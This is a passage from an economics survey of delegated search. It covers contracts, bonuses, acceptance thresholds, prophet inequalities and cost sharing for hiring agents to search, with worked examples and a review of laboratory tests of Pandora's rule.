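| A choice: 24.2 above 60, or 16 above 32 | 55.8 | 32 | 43.9 |
| 16 for anything above 32 | 50 | 32 | 41 |
| 10.8 from 24 to 60, and 30.8 above 60 | 49.2 | 31.2 | 40.2 |
| Everything above 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
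| 20 for anything above 60 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

Search of the poor source now stops too early, at 24 instead of 32. Ulbricht proves the same for a continuous range of sources, under conditions on how they differ and how likely each is. The agent stops too early with every source except the best one. The principal's threshold solves

c + D = E[max(0, x − z)],

where D is the extra profit she must leave to agents with better sources when she raises this source's target, weighted by how likely those sources are. In the example, D is about 4.5, so the company sets the poor source's target as if each test cost 12.5 instead of 8. If the chance of a rich source exceeds about 0.89, the target falls to zero. The company then pays for one test of the poor source and accepts whatever it yields. The contractor gains nothing by lying to get this contract, because one test costs 8 with either source.

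A flat bonus minimises the profit from lying because it pays no more for an excellent result than for an adequate one. The company could instead offer a debt contract, which would let a contractor who reported a poor source keep everything above 32 rather than receive a bonus of 16. A truthful contractor would still break even, but one with the rich source would earn 28 by lying, because only that contractor could find compounds worth more than 64. The debt contract would lead the lying contractor to search up to the efficient threshold of 60, but the contractor would keep the whole benefit.

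Ulbricht shows that a single schedule, with a small payment for a moderate result and a larger one for a high result, always costs more than a choice of bonuses that achieves the same thresholds. With a single schedule, a contractor that has found a compound worth 50 can collect the smaller payment at once, so the larger one must exceed it by at least 20 to keep the contractor testing. This produces the payments of 10.8 and 30.8 in the table. When the contractor must choose a bonus in advance, it loses only 2.3 by giving up the smaller one.

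The advantage over debt depends on how much the company knows. To design the two bonuses, it needs to know both possible distributions and how likely each is. If it knows only that the contractor has access to a source like the poor one, the debt contract guarantees it 32 whatever else the contractor can find.

Ulbricht suggests that ordinary commissions may come close to the best menu. A recruiter may charge a percentage of the first year's salary, but the fee is nearly fixed if the client and recruiter agree on a salary range beforehand. Their first discussion of the range serves as the choice of a target. This explanation is plausible when candidates differ mainly in quality, but not when the agent's task is to obtain the highest price.

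Halac, Kartik and Liu reach a similar conclusion in *Contracts for Experimentation* about an agent who learns whether a project is promising by working on it. Learning, private knowledge and hidden effort prevent efficiency only in combination, and simple contracts are again optimal. A principal who cannot use payments can still set rules for the search. Bajoori and Wirtz (2022) study this case in *Optimal delegated search with learning and no monetary transfers*, where an agent looks for the lowest price and privately knows the price distribution. Under the best single rule, the highest acceptable price rises as the principal revises her beliefs. She can do better by offering a choice of rules, each with a fixed threshold and a minimum number of offers.

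### Deadlines and falling bonuses

The threshold stays at 60 only if the contractor can go on testing or return to earlier finds. *The When and How of Delegated Search* (Zorc, Tsetlin and colleagues, 2025) studies a search that must end after a fixed number of periods and in which the principal loses any alternative she does not accept at once. The best contract pays a fixed fee per period, which replaces what the agent could earn elsewhere, plus a bonus for a suitable find. The bonus falls over time, on a schedule set in advance, while the range of acceptable values widens.

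The compound example shows why, assuming the contractor has no other use for its time and cares only about average profit. With one test left, the company should accept any compound, so that last test is worth 50 − 8 = 42. With two left, it should therefore accept only a compound worth more than 42. Working backwards gives the following contract.

| Tests left | Accept values above | Chance of success | Bonus |
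|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60 | 0.40 | 20 |
| 4 | 54.9 | 0.45 | 17.7 |
| 3 | 50.8 | 0.49 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 42 | 0.58 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The bonus falls because success becomes easier, so a smaller payment covers the cost of a test. The contractor breaks even on each test and gains nothing by waiting. With recall, the threshold would stay at 60 until the tests ran out, and the company would then take the best compound found. The fall in the bonus therefore depends on both the deadline and the loss of earlier finds.

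A contractor paid this way still bears the risk of a long search. In the version without a deadline, it needs at least three tests 36 per cent of the time, and then its costs exceed its bonus of 20. Zorc and colleagues assume an agent who dislikes such risk, and their proofs give a reason for flat bonuses unrelated to lying. The agent can decide which range of values to deliver, but the exact value within that range depends on luck. Tying pay to the exact value would only add risk, for which the principal would have to compensate the agent. Debt is unattractive here for the same reason.

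Risk aversion also lowers the threshold. A risk-averse contractor might value an even chance of 20 or nothing at 9 instead of 10. If its attitude to risk does not depend on its wealth, it needs a bonus of 23.1 instead of 20 to search for compounds above 60, and 67.2 instead of 40 for compounds above 80, which turn up one time in five. If the chance of success is below about 0.15, no bonus is large enough, because the value it places on even an enormous prize has an upper limit. Zorc and colleagues find that the principal obtains the first best if the agent is risk-neutral and the search has no deadline.

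The cost of rewarding rare successes also affects whether to hire an agent. In the model, a principal can search in-house or pay an agent who searches faster. She should hire the agent when little time is left, because she will accept a wide range of results. With a long horizon, she can hold out for a high value, and searching in-house may be better. If hiring is best with a given number of periods left, it is also best with any smaller number.

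### When nobody can write the value into a contract

The contract so far specifies which values earn a bonus, but a court may be unable to verify the value of a compound or the quality of a job candidate, even if both parties can judge it. The principal can then base payments only on whether the agent delivered something and whether she accepted it. Zorc and colleagues find that she should use two schemes in turn. Early in the search, she pays a small bonus for every alternative the agent brings, even if she rejects it. Later, she pays a larger bonus only for an alternative she accepts, and this bonus falls over time.

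The change comes from a trade-off between the agent's risk and the principal's cost of evaluating what he brings. Suppose it costs the company 1.5 to evaluate a compound, and the contractor is as averse to risk as in the last example. Paying 8 for every compound removes the contractor's risk but requires an evaluation each time, so each test costs the company 9.5. If the company pays only for compounds it accepts, the contractor brings only those worth accepting. This costs an average of 9.8 per test with a threshold of 60, because the contractor wants extra pay for the risk, but only 9.4 with a threshold of 42. The company should therefore pay for every compound while its standards are high, and later switch to paying only for those it accepts.

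Paying for every delivery works only if the agent cannot produce an alternative without searching. A recruiter who could send unscreened names would collect the early bonus without searching. The later scheme relies on the principal's honesty, because she might reject an alternative after seeing it to avoid paying the bonus. Zorc and colleagues assume that she commits in advance to what she will accept.

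Lewis (2012), in *A theory of delegated search for the best alternative*, also finds that the best contract depends on what the parties can specify. If they can specify performance fully, the best contract sets deadlines and pays bonuses for finishing early. If they can specify it only partly, ordinary pay for performance is best. If they cannot specify it at all, the principal should hold an option to buy the result. If the purchase price is fixed, the agent earns no more for an outstanding result than for one just worth buying, whereas under a debt contract he would keep all of the extra value.

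### Hidden effort and hidden progress

An agent may also control the pace of the search, as in *Search Agency* (Lewis and Ottaviani 2008), where he chooses at every moment how hard to work. Each extra unit of effort speeds up discovery by less than the last. He can keep his best find, and the principal cannot commit to a contract for longer than one short period. Even if she sees every find, she cannot obtain the first best, because a reward high enough to justify the last unit of effort more than pays for the earlier ones. For example, if the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of effort, the agent's expected gain from a discovery must be twice his effort cost. The reward for finishing must also compensate him for the future profit he loses when the job ends. To save on these payments, the principal accepts a slower search that ends at a lower threshold.

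Lewis and Ottaviani see both effects in the evidence on house sales described at the start. They add that agents' own homes sell faster after adjusting for price.

Deadlines do not help this principal. If a deadline passed without success, the prospects would be the same as before and she would want to continue, so the agent ignores her threat to stop. Replacing him would cost money, and the prospect of being replaced would hardly increase his effort, because even a hard-working agent will usually find nothing in a short period. Lewis's contract with deadlines and early bonuses is therefore useful only to a principal whose threats the agent believes.

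The principal may also be unable to see intermediate finds. Whether this matters depends on how a find changes the agent's incentives. If a find lowers his cost of further search, the principal will want to cut his reward for finishing, so he has reason to hide the find. She can avoid this by paying him, for each disclosure, exactly what he will lose from the later cut. He then reports every find, and the search proceeds as if she had seen them all herself.

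No such arrangement works if an intermediate find makes the agent less eager to finish because he enjoys the work more. The principal would then raise the final reward after a partial success, so an agent who has already finished can report only part of what he has found and wait for the reward to rise. Suspecting this, the principal raises the reward only gradually. Lewis and Ottaviani call the result a "two-sided holdup", with late delivery and rising costs, and conclude that monitoring is most valuable in this case.

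Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, finds a case in which the principal does best not to pay for reports. The agent works on one project of unknown quality, such as a drug, and may privately see a sign that it is good before he achieves a success that both sides can verify. Each failure makes the project look worse, whereas a bad draw from a known source does not change the outlook for later draws. The best contract sets a schedule of bonuses for success in advance. The bonus rises during a research stage and then drops to a low, constant level, at which only an agent who has seen the favourable sign keeps working.

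If the principal cut the bonus after the agent reported a favourable sign, the agent would hide the sign to keep the higher bonus. With a posted schedule, he gains nothing by hiding a sign or inventing one. The bonus rises over time because early work may also produce a favourable sign, which would make the remaining bonuses worth more to the agent. As the research stage runs out, he has less to gain from such a sign, so the bonus must provide more of the incentive. If the agent could also hide a success, a rising bonus would let him earn more by announcing it later. For that case, Li gives conditions under which the best bonus never rises.

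## Steering the agent without payments

Some principals cannot pay for results. A competition authority can approve or reject a merger, but it cannot pay the firms to propose one that is better for consumers. A company may pay fixed salaries in one of its divisions. These principals can still decide in advance which results to accept, who bears the search costs and what the agent learns. Each of these choices changes the agent's indices. Economists usually trace the theory of delegation by rules to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis.

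### Acceptance sets

An acceptance set is the list of results that the principal commits in advance to accept. The agent searches and proposes one result. If it is on the list, the principal adopts it and the agent enjoys whatever private benefit it brings him. Otherwise nobody gains anything. The agent therefore computes each project's index from acceptable results only:

c = E[max(0, a(x) − z)],

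where a(x) is his benefit from a result with payoff x if the principal accepts it, and zero if she does not.

Suppose the company assigns alpha and omega to a division whose staff earn fixed salaries. The division gains 40 in reputation and future budget if the company adopts alpha, however much alpha saves, and 120 if it adopts a successful omega. The division and the company each count the full search cost as a loss, because the division spends its own time and budget and the company treats that spending as its own.

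| What the company accepts | Alpha's index for the division | Omega's index for the division | What the division does | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any saving | 25 | 20 | Alpha only | 62.5 |
| 100 or 240 | 10 | 20 | Omega, then alpha if omega fails | 56 |
| 100 only | 10 | −20 | Alpha only | 35 |
| 240 only | −15 | 20 | Omega only | 28 |

If the company refuses a saving of 55, alpha becomes less attractive to the agent, who then searches in the order the company wants. But the company must turn down 55 whenever alpha yields it, and this loss outweighs the gain from the better order. The company does best to accept any saving, which leaves it with 62.5, compared with a first best of 78.

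A stricter set can also end the search early. If the division gained only 25 from alpha, refusing 55 would lower alpha's index from 10 to −2.5, and the division would stop searching if omega failed.

The rule works only if the division believes the company will enforce it. Once omega has failed and alpha has yielded 55, the company would rather take the 55 than nothing. A division that expects the company to give in will assume that either of alpha's possible savings will be accepted, and will start with alpha.

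A principal can also make some proposals more troublesome without forbidding them. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* cites work by Attila Ambrus and Georgy Egorov on organisations that use bureaucracy in this way. If proposing alpha required paperwork that cost the division 5, alpha's index would fall to 20 and tie with omega's. If the division broke the tie in the company's favour, it would start with omega and still hand over a saving of 55. The company would get 74 even if it counted the paperwork as a loss.

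More elaborate procedures, with several reports or rounds of discussion, don't benefit the principal as long as they involve no randomness. Jon and Robert Kleinberg prove this by listing every result such a procedure could produce. If the principal instead accepts anything on that list, the agent proposes the same result he would have brought about under the original procedure.

### Thresholds and prophet inequalities

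Economists had mostly looked for the best acceptance set, which is often intricate. Jon and Robert Kleinberg asked how much a simple set can guarantee. In one of their two models, the agent examines an agreed number of candidates, drawn independently from the same distribution, and proposes one. Each candidate has one value for the principal and another for the agent. The principal sees only the proposal, and her benchmark is the best candidate the agent examined.

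Their answer comes from a result about gambling. A gambler sees a series of independent prizes one at a time. She knows their distributions but must take or refuse each prize before she sees the next. A prophet who can foresee every prize always takes the largest. A prophet inequality guarantees that the gambler can get, on average, at least a fixed fraction of what the prophet gets. In the best-known one, the fraction is one half. Ester Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that a gambler can secure this by setting a single threshold and taking the first prize that exceeds it.

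To see why, let θ be the median of the largest prize, so that the largest prize exceeds θ half the time. The prophet averages at most

θ + Σ E[max(0, x_i − θ)].

The gambler takes the first prize above θ. Half the time there is one, and she gets at least θ. She also gets the excess x_i − θ whenever prize *i* is above θ and no other prize is. The other prizes are all at or below θ with probability at least one half, independently of prize *i*. She therefore averages at least half of the prophet's bound. If a prize can equal θ exactly, she may have to accept such prizes too.

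The proof works for any order of the prizes, so it can be applied to delegation. If the principal accepts any candidate above θ, the agent proposes his favourite among those that pass. A gambler who saw the candidates in the agent's order of preference, favourite first, and used the same threshold would take the same one. **The principal can therefore secure half of the first best however badly the agent's interests conflict with hers.** She needs to know how many candidates he will examine and how their values to her are distributed, but not what he prefers.

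Suppose a contractor agrees to test four compounds whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The best of the four is worth 80 on average. If the contractor prefers the least valuable compounds, perhaps because they are the easiest to make, a company that accepts anything gets only 20 on average. The median value of the best compound is 84.1. If the company accepts only compounds worth at least that much, it gets 45.7 on average, slightly more than the guaranteed 40. With a threshold of 60, it gets 65.5. The median threshold's guarantee holds for every distribution, but a company that knows its distribution can often do much better with a different threshold.

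The guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, if the agent's values are unrelated to the principal's and both are continuous. If the principal can also see how much the agent gains from his proposal, she can secure close to 74.5 per cent when there are many candidates by demanding more from proposals that the agent likes more. His favourites correspond to the first prizes in the gambler's line, when the gambler should be choosy because many prizes are still to come.

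These guarantees assume that the agent sees all the candidates before proposing one. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent who must propose or discard each find before he sees the next. Conflicting interests then reduce the principal's payoff more. If the two parties' payoffs from each option are related by a factor β, the principal can secure a fraction of order 1/log β, and no rule can guarantee a fraction of higher order than log log β/log β.

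### Costly search for two-valued projects

The Kleinbergs' other model adds search costs. Both parties know the list of projects, and each project either succeeds or fails. A success has a known value to each party, and a failure is worth nothing to either. For instance, a regulator and the merging firms might both know the standard ways to structure a merger, but not which are feasible in this case.

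The agent works through the acceptable projects in descending order of his own index and proposes the first success. The principal cannot choose this order, but she can decide which projects to allow. She can secure half of the first best, after search costs, by accepting successes only from projects whose index, computed from her own payoffs, is above a threshold.

The proof combines the prophet inequality with capped values. Because the first success ends the search, the agent never finds a success that the principal then gives up. The principal's average payoff after costs is therefore the average capped value of the project she accepts. She faces the capped values in the agent's order and takes the first one above the threshold. By the prophet inequality, she gets at least half of the first best, which equals the expected maximum capped value.

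The threshold applies to the index rather than the payoff, because a high payoff can cost too much to find. If omega cost 45 to develop, its index would be 15. A company with a threshold of 50 should then refuse omega even if it succeeds and would save 240, so that the division never spends 45 developing it.

Delegation often loses the principal much less than half of the first best. Suppose the division can develop omega or gamma and prefers gamma, which costs 5 and saves 100 half the time. If the company accepts either, it gets 59 on average, compared with a first best of 64. But half is the most that can be guaranteed in general. Suppose two projects are free to develop, and one is certain to pay 10 while the other pays 1,000 with a chance of one in a hundred. The first best is 19.9. If the agent prefers the safe project, the principal gets 10 on average, about half of the first best,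 whether she accepts both projects or only one.

If the agent can investigate only some of the projects, the principal can choose a good shorter list and apply a threshold to it. This guarantees her about 32 per cent of what she could get by searching herself under the same limit.

### When the principal keeps almost nothing

In *Delegated Pandora's Box*, Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022) asked whether the result extends to projects with more than two outcomes. Their running example is a firm that asks a recruitment agency to find one employee. They use the term delegation gap for the worst-case ratio of the principal's payoff with an agent to the first best. Despite the name, a larger gap is better for her, and a gap of one half means that she can always secure at least half of the first best.

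They found that without the restriction to two outcomes, no fixed fraction is safe. A version of their example has ten identical projects that each cost 95 to search. Each project pays the principal 1,000 with a 10% chance and nothing otherwise. Independently, it is worth 20,000 to the agent with a 0.5% chance and nothing otherwise. Both parties count the full search costs.

1. The principal's index for each project is 1,000 − 95/0.1 = 50. The first best is 50 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 32.6.
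2. The agent's average benefit from a project is 100, only 5 more than the cost. If the principal refuses results that only he values, his average benefit falls to 10. If she refuses results that they both value, it falls to 90. Either way he will not investigate the project.
3. She must therefore accept everything he values in any project she wants him to investigate. His index for such a project is 20,000 − 95 × 200 = 1,000.
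4. A result that only she values is worth nothing to him, so he does not stop when he finds one. He goes on through all the permitted projects unless he finds a prize of his own.
5. If she permits one project, she gets 100 − 95 = 5. A second project would add 90 to her average payoff, since she can use only one prize, but the agent would nearly always investigate it, at a cost of 95.

She therefore keeps 5 out of 32.6, or about 15 per cent. With *n* projects and a small enough profit margin on each, she keeps a fraction of about 1/(0.63*n*), which is less than 2 per cent with a hundred projects.

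Two-valued projects avoid both problems in this example. A success is valuable to both parties, so the principal never has to accept a worthless result to keep the agent interested. The agent stops at the first success because it is worth at least as much to him as any remaining project's index. Bechtel and colleagues show that the principal can still get a quarter of the first best from two-valued projects when the agent may hand over several results subject to a matroid constraint.

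The example requires projects on which both parties barely break even and an agent whose prizes are unrelated to the principal's. The principal also loses little in absolute terms, since the first best is only 32.6 even though the prize is 1,000. The example shows a risk for projects with thin margins more than for delegation in general. By contrast, the division's 40 from alpha is well above alpha's cost of 15, so the company has room to be strict.

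### Three ways of sharing the costs

In the ten-project example, the principal cannot be strict because the agent has to cover his costs. Bechtel and colleagues therefore compare three ways of dividing those costs.

So far, each party has borne a fixed share of every search cost. Rescaling their payoffs makes this equivalent to charging each of them the full cost. Even if every cost falls by some fixed percentage, the principal still cannot be sure of any fixed fraction of the original first best.

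The principal could instead pay all the search costs, as employers do when they cover travel and hotel bills for job interviews. In the alpha and omega example, the division's index for each project would then be its highest possible benefit from that project, which is 120 for omega and 40 for alpha. The division starts with omega, stops if omega succeeds and otherwise develops alpha, so the company gets the full 78.

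But an agent who searches for free has little reason to stop. Suppose the agent with ten projects prefers some results to others. If the principal permits all ten projects and accepts any result worth 1,000 to her, he will investigate all of them in the hope of finding an acceptable result that he likes better. She then pays 950 in search costs for an average payoff of 651. In the worst case, the fraction of the first best that she keeps shrinks at least as fast as one over the fourth root of *n*, the number of projects. She can secure half of the first best, calculated at the original search costs, if the agent can search at half those costs, as an experienced contractor might.

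The most flexible arrangement lets the principal decide how to split the cost of each project. She sets a threshold for acceptable results and calculates the agent's average benefit from them. If this benefit is less than the project's cost, she charges him an amount equal to the benefit and pays the rest herself. He then breaks even on these projects and is willing to search as she wishes. If his benefit is more than the cost, he pays the full cost.

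With the ten projects, she can accept only results worth 1,000 to her. The agent's average benefit from such results is 10 per project, so she charges him 10 per investigation and pays the remaining 85 of the cost. He is now willing to stop at the first acceptable result. She gains 15 on average from each investigation, and he makes about 6.5 of them, so she gets 97.7 in total. This exceeds the first best of 32.6 because the agent bears part of the cost.

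| Who pays for an investigation | What the principal can secure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Both, in fixed proportions | Half of the first best for a single two-valued project; no fixed fraction in general | An agent who can cover his part of the cost |
| The principal | No fixed fraction, but half if search is also half as expensive | An agent who breaks ties in her favour |
| Both, in proportions she sets for each project | At least an eighth, including under matroid constraints | Knowledge of the agent's payoffs |

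Bechtel and colleagues show that even flexible cost sharing cannot guarantee much more than half. The example with a safe 10 and a remote chance of 1,000 still applies, because when search costs are tiny, there is almost nothing to share. If the principal does not know the agent's payoffs, she cannot tell how much to charge him, and the guarantee again disappears. Bechtel and colleagues leave open whether she could do better by accepting some proposals only with a certain probability.

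### When the agent can lie about a proposal

So far, the principal has been able to see what a proposal is worth. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025), the principal must inspect a project, at a cost, to verify its value. The agent already knows the value of every project, so he has no search costs, but he may lie. The principal can consult him, inspect any project, or take one without inspecting it, as a single searcher sometimes can.

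An agent's advice can be very valuable even if the company does not trust the agent. Suppose there are a hundred technologies, each with a one in a hundred chance of saving 100, and each costs 1 to inspect. On average, the company gains nothing by inspecting them itself, because every index is 100 − 1/0.01 = 0, and gains 1 by taking one without inspecting it. If the agent proposes one and the company inspects only that one, the company gets 99 whenever at least one technology works, which averages 62.8. The agent has no reason to propose a technology that would fail the inspection.

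When inspection is very expensive, however, the principal may do better to take the most promising project unseen. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee a fixed fraction of what a principal who knew all the values would get. They therefore compare simple rules with the best rule available to a principal who does not know the agent's preferences. If consulting the agent is free, that best rule earns at most

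max E[x_i] + E[max over i of max(0, x_i − c_i)].

Taking the best project without inspecting it earns the first term. Asking for one proposal, inspecting it and accepting it if it passes a threshold earns at least half of the second term. The better of these two plans therefore earns at least a third of what the best rule would, and at least half if every inspection costs the same.

If consultation has a price, the guarantee depends on how that price compares with the second term. If the price is a quarter of that term, for example, the principal can still secure a quarter of what the best rule would earn. If consultation is expensive enough, she can secure almost half by choosing between consulting the agent and inspecting by herself. Hajiaghayi and colleagues leave the range in between as an open problem.

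### Several agents

A research foundation may invite proposals from many groups and fund one of them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2025) studies this case without search costs. If *k* agents have identical sets of projects, a simple threshold loses at most a fraction of order (ln *k*)/*k* of the first best. No rule can reduce the worst-case loss below order 1/*k*.

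Bechtel and Dughmi show that the principal benefits mostly from the larger pool of acceptable results, rather than from competition between the agents. They get the same guarantees for agents who do not compete at all and want only to hurt the principal, as long as the agents keep some chance of winning.

For example, suppose ten contractors test four compounds each, and each contractor proposes the worst compound that passes. With a threshold of 90, the company gets 95.8 on average from the best proposal, and the best of all forty compounds averages 97.6. The company therefore gets 98 per cent of the first best, compared with 82 per cent when it set a threshold of 60 for a single such contractor.

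This works only if the agents are similar. If one agent holds all the valuable projects, the others add nothing and the guarantee returns to one half. Bechtel and Dughmi also leave open what happens when search is costly. Each agent would then weigh its search costs against a smaller chance of winning, so inviting more agents could discourage all of them from searching.

### Telling the agent less

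Sometimes only the principal can judge a result. For example, a contractor may be able to make a compound but not measure its value to the company. Xiao, Hu and Wang (2022; published in *Management Science* in 2026), in *Information Design of a Delegated Search*, show how a principal can use this advantage to prolong a search. The agent pays for each attempt and decides when to stop. The number of attempts is limited, and the two parties split the final payoff in a fixed proportion. After each attempt, the principal decides how much to tell the agent about the result.

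Suppose a contractor receives 25 per cent of a compound's value and can make at most two tests at a cost of 8 each. If the company reports the exact value of the first compound, the contractor goes on only if it is worth less than 20, as calculated earlier. If the company instead reports only whether the compound is worth less than 41.8, a contractor who hears that it is knows only that the value lies between 0 and 41.8. A second test would improve on it by 32 on average, and a quarter of this is 8, the cost of the test. The contractor therefore goes on even when the first compound is worth 40, although it would have stopped had it known the value. This raises the average value of the final compound from 58.1 to 63.4 without changing the contractor's share.

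Giving no report would not work in this example. The contractor would expect a second test to add 16.7, of which its share is only 4.2, so it would stop after one test.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the best policy always takes this form. The principal announces a series of acceptance standards in advance and recommends another attempt whenever the current payoff is below the standard. How she sets the standards depends on recall:

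- With recall, she uses a constant standard up to a certain attempt, and it may tell the agent nothing at all. After that she lowers the standard at each attempt, to the level at which the agent's expected gain from one more attempt equals his cost.
- Without recall, the standards fall throughout. They are the thresholds she would use if she searched by herself at a higher "shadow cost", which reflects how hard it is to persuade the agent to go on.

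Zorc and colleagues also found that the range of acceptable results should widen over time, but in their model the principal pays for results and can adjust the bonus. The principal in Xiao and colleagues' model relies instead on the agent's trust in its reports. If the company reported a disappointing result after every first test, the contractor would learn to ignore the reports.

### Changing the index before the search

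Information can also change where a search begins. *Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who decides what an advertisement reveals to a buyer, who can then pay to inspect the product. The advertisement changes the buyer's beliefs, and therefore the product's index. A buyer who follows Pandora's rule always takes the option with the highest capped value, so the seller makes a sale whenever the product's capped value, computed with the new index, exceeds that of the buyer's best alternative.

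Suppose the company already has a process that saves 80. Alpha's index is 70, so the company will not investigate alpha, even though alpha has a one-half chance of saving 100. If alpha's supplier can prove in advance how much alpha would save, proof that it would save 100 raises the index to 100 − 15 = 85. The company then investigates and adopts alpha, so the supplier's chance of a sale rises from zero to one half.

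The best advertisement is harder to find when the seller does not know the buyer's alternatives. A more precise signal produces a higher index, but for fewer versions of the product. Du and colleagues give a test for whether an advertising policy is optimal and use it to confirm an equilibrium between two competing sellers. They also give an algorithm that finds a policy whose chance of a sale is as close as desired to the highest possible.

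Their seller wants to make a sale, but a principal could use the same method to improve a search. Suppose the company can run a free pilot of omega, which half the time shows that omega will fail and otherwise raises its chance of success to 0.4. If the company shares the result, the division's index for omega after a good pilot is 120 − 20/0.4 = 70, above alpha's 25. The division then starts with omega after a good pilot and develops only alpha after a bad one. The company gets 88 on average instead of 62.5, without refusing any result or refunding any cost.

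### Which instrument to use

If the principal can pay for results and knows the projects, payments are usually the best choice, since they can achieve the first best with an agent who cares only about money. They can also be cheap when the agent already has his own reasons to search. For example, a bonus of 5 for a successful omega would raise the division's index for omega from 20 to 25, equal to alpha's. The company would pay the bonus one time in five, at an average cost of 1, and the average saving would rise from 77.5 to 110.

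The company could achieve the same result by refunding 1 of the 20 that omega costs. The bonus requires it to verify that omega succeeded, while the refund requires it to verify that the division developed omega. Cost sharing therefore suits searches that leave records, such as interviews and laboratory tests, but not searches that consist mainly of thinking. Refunding all costs is reasonable when the list of projects is short, but risky when an agent can always find something else to investigate.

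An acceptance rule requires less of the principal, who has to judge only the proposal and can set a threshold without knowing what the agent wants. The rule works best when projects clearly succeed or fail and the agent has much to gain from a success. It works badly when many results are mediocre, as with alpha's 55, or when the agent barely covers his search costs. In those cases the principal should first try to reduce those costs, because a stricter rule might end the search.

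A principal can use information to steer the agent only if the principal knows something the agent does not and the agent believes what the principal says. A company that has run a pilot, or that alone can measure a compound's value, meets the first condition. A client who hires a specialist for their greater knowledge usually does not meet it, and so has to rely on the other instruments.

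## Testing whether a searcher follows the index

Most of the contracts and acceptance rules described so far rely on the agent searching by index. A researcher can compare what the agent did with what Pandora's rule implies, but cannot observe the agent computing an index.

### What to look for in a search record

A researcher who knows every project's cost and payoff distribution, and who sees each investigation and its result in order, can check whether the searcher followed the index. The searcher should have investigated projects in descending order of index, regardless of what she found, and stopped as soon as no remaining index exceeded the best payoff she had found.

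Pandora's rule also restricts when she may return to an earlier find. The find must be no higher than the index of the last project she investigated, because otherwise she should have stopped before investigating that project. It must also be no lower than any remaining index, because otherwise she should keep searching. For example, suppose she has two projects, alpha and one whose index is 60. If she finds 55 in alpha and then only 20 in the other project, she should return to the 55. She should never return to a find of 100 from alpha, because she should have stopped searching when she found it.

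For a hired agent, the researcher has to use the agent's payments and the indices they induce instead. For example, a contractor with a half share who develops alpha and stops is following the rule, although an owner who did the same would be making a mistake.

### What final results can hide

A company often sees only the process the contractor hands over. The table shows how often each saving would appear under six search plans for alpha and omega.

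| Plan | 240 | 100 | 55 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, then alpha if omega fails (Pandora's rule) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Alpha, then omega in either case | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Omega, then alpha in either case | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Alpha, then omega only after 55 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Alpha only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Omega only | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The first three plans produce the same results. The second searches in the wrong order and the third searches for too long, but both mistakes only add to search costs, so the company would need the full record to detect them. Stopping too early does change the results, but even a contractor who follows Pandora's rule has a 4 per cent chance of producing no saving of 240 in fourteen such jobs. The company would therefore need to see about fourteen jobs without that saving before it could be fairly confident that the contractor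 was neglecting omega.

### Two boxes, a hundred times

Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris (2022), in *Pandora's Rules in the Laboratory*, tested the rule on sixty people at the University of Cyprus. Each subject played a hundred rounds with two boxes. The risky box held 100 coins with probability 0.25, the safe box held X coins with probability 0.5, and each was otherwise empty. X varied between 41 and 99, and subjects saw it at the start of each round. Opening a box cost 20 coins.

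Half of the subjects could keep only a box they had opened, as in Weitzman's problem. For them the risky box has an index of 100 − 20/0.25 = 20 and the safe box has an index of X − 40. They should open the risky box first if X is below 60 and the safe box first if X is above 60. In both cases they should open the second box only if the first is empty.

These subjects opened the right box first in 74 per cent of rounds and made every choice correctly in 58 per cent. They did little better in the last fifty rounds than over the whole session. Always opening the safe box first would have been right about 68 per cent of the time, not much less often than the subjects were.

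Subjects responded to X, opening the safe box first more often when it could hold more. But Lykopoulos and colleagues estimate that they switched at about 67 instead of 60, which would fit a mild taste for risk. Subjects opened the risky box first in 31 per cent of rounds, and the rule prescribes about 32 per cent. This average makes their ordering look nearly perfect because errors in the two directions almost cancelled out.

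The subjects ended each round with 55.2 coins on average, including the 40 they started with. Perfect play would have left them with about 58, and opening the wrong box first every time, with no other mistakes, would have left them with about 56. So unless the subjects were unlucky, most of their loss came from choices they made after opening the first box. In more than a fifth of the rounds that they began correctly, they later made a mistake, either by stopping when the first box was empty or by paying to open the second box when they already had a prize.

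The other thirty subjects could also take the second box unopened, as in Doval's version of the problem. Their best plan was always to open the risky box first and, if it was empty, take the safe one unopened. They made every choice correctly in 75 per cent of rounds overall and 82 per cent of the last fifty. When Lykopoulos and colleagues kept X fixed in further sessions, the difference in learning between the two versions disappeared. The researchers concluded that the first group had failed to improve mainly because its best order kept changing with X.

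### Looking one step ahead

Unlike the Cyprus experiment, *Costly Information Acquisition* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2006) tested the index against a specific rival rule, in an experiment with 129 students at Harvard. The rival rule, called directed cognition, treats each investigation as if it were the last, so it ranks projects by expected gain, a mistake described earlier.

Each game offered a sure dollar and two uncertain projects that cost a dollar each to investigate. In one game, a long shot paid $21 with probability 0.09 and a likelier project paid $10 with probability 0.76. The long shot has a higher index than the likelier project (9.9 compared with 8.7), but a lower expected gain over the sure dollar ($0.80 compared with $5.84).

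In the five games where the two rules disagreed, 34 per cent of first moves fitted the index and 63 per cent fitted the one-step rule. In five other games the rules agreed, and 74 per cent of first moves fitted both, so about a quarter would count as errors under either rule. In the games where the rules disagreed, 47 per cent of subjects never followed the index from start to finish, and 16 per cent never followed the one-step rule from start to finish.

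This is the clearest evidence against the index as a description of how people order a search, but the mistake cost subjects very little. In the game just described, the index order is worth $7.11 on average and the other order $7.03. Across the five games, the wrong order costs between 2 and 10 cents. Subjects therefore had almost no financial reason to work out the better order, while a contractor with a large development budget would have much more. Gabaix and colleagues also mention a referee's suggestion that people might start with the long shot if it paid $70 with probability 0.1, since people tend to overweight small probabilities.

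The final outcomes of these games could not separate the two theories statistically, partly because they depended so heavily on luck. The experiment would have been inconclusive without the record of first moves.

### More boxes and stated thresholds

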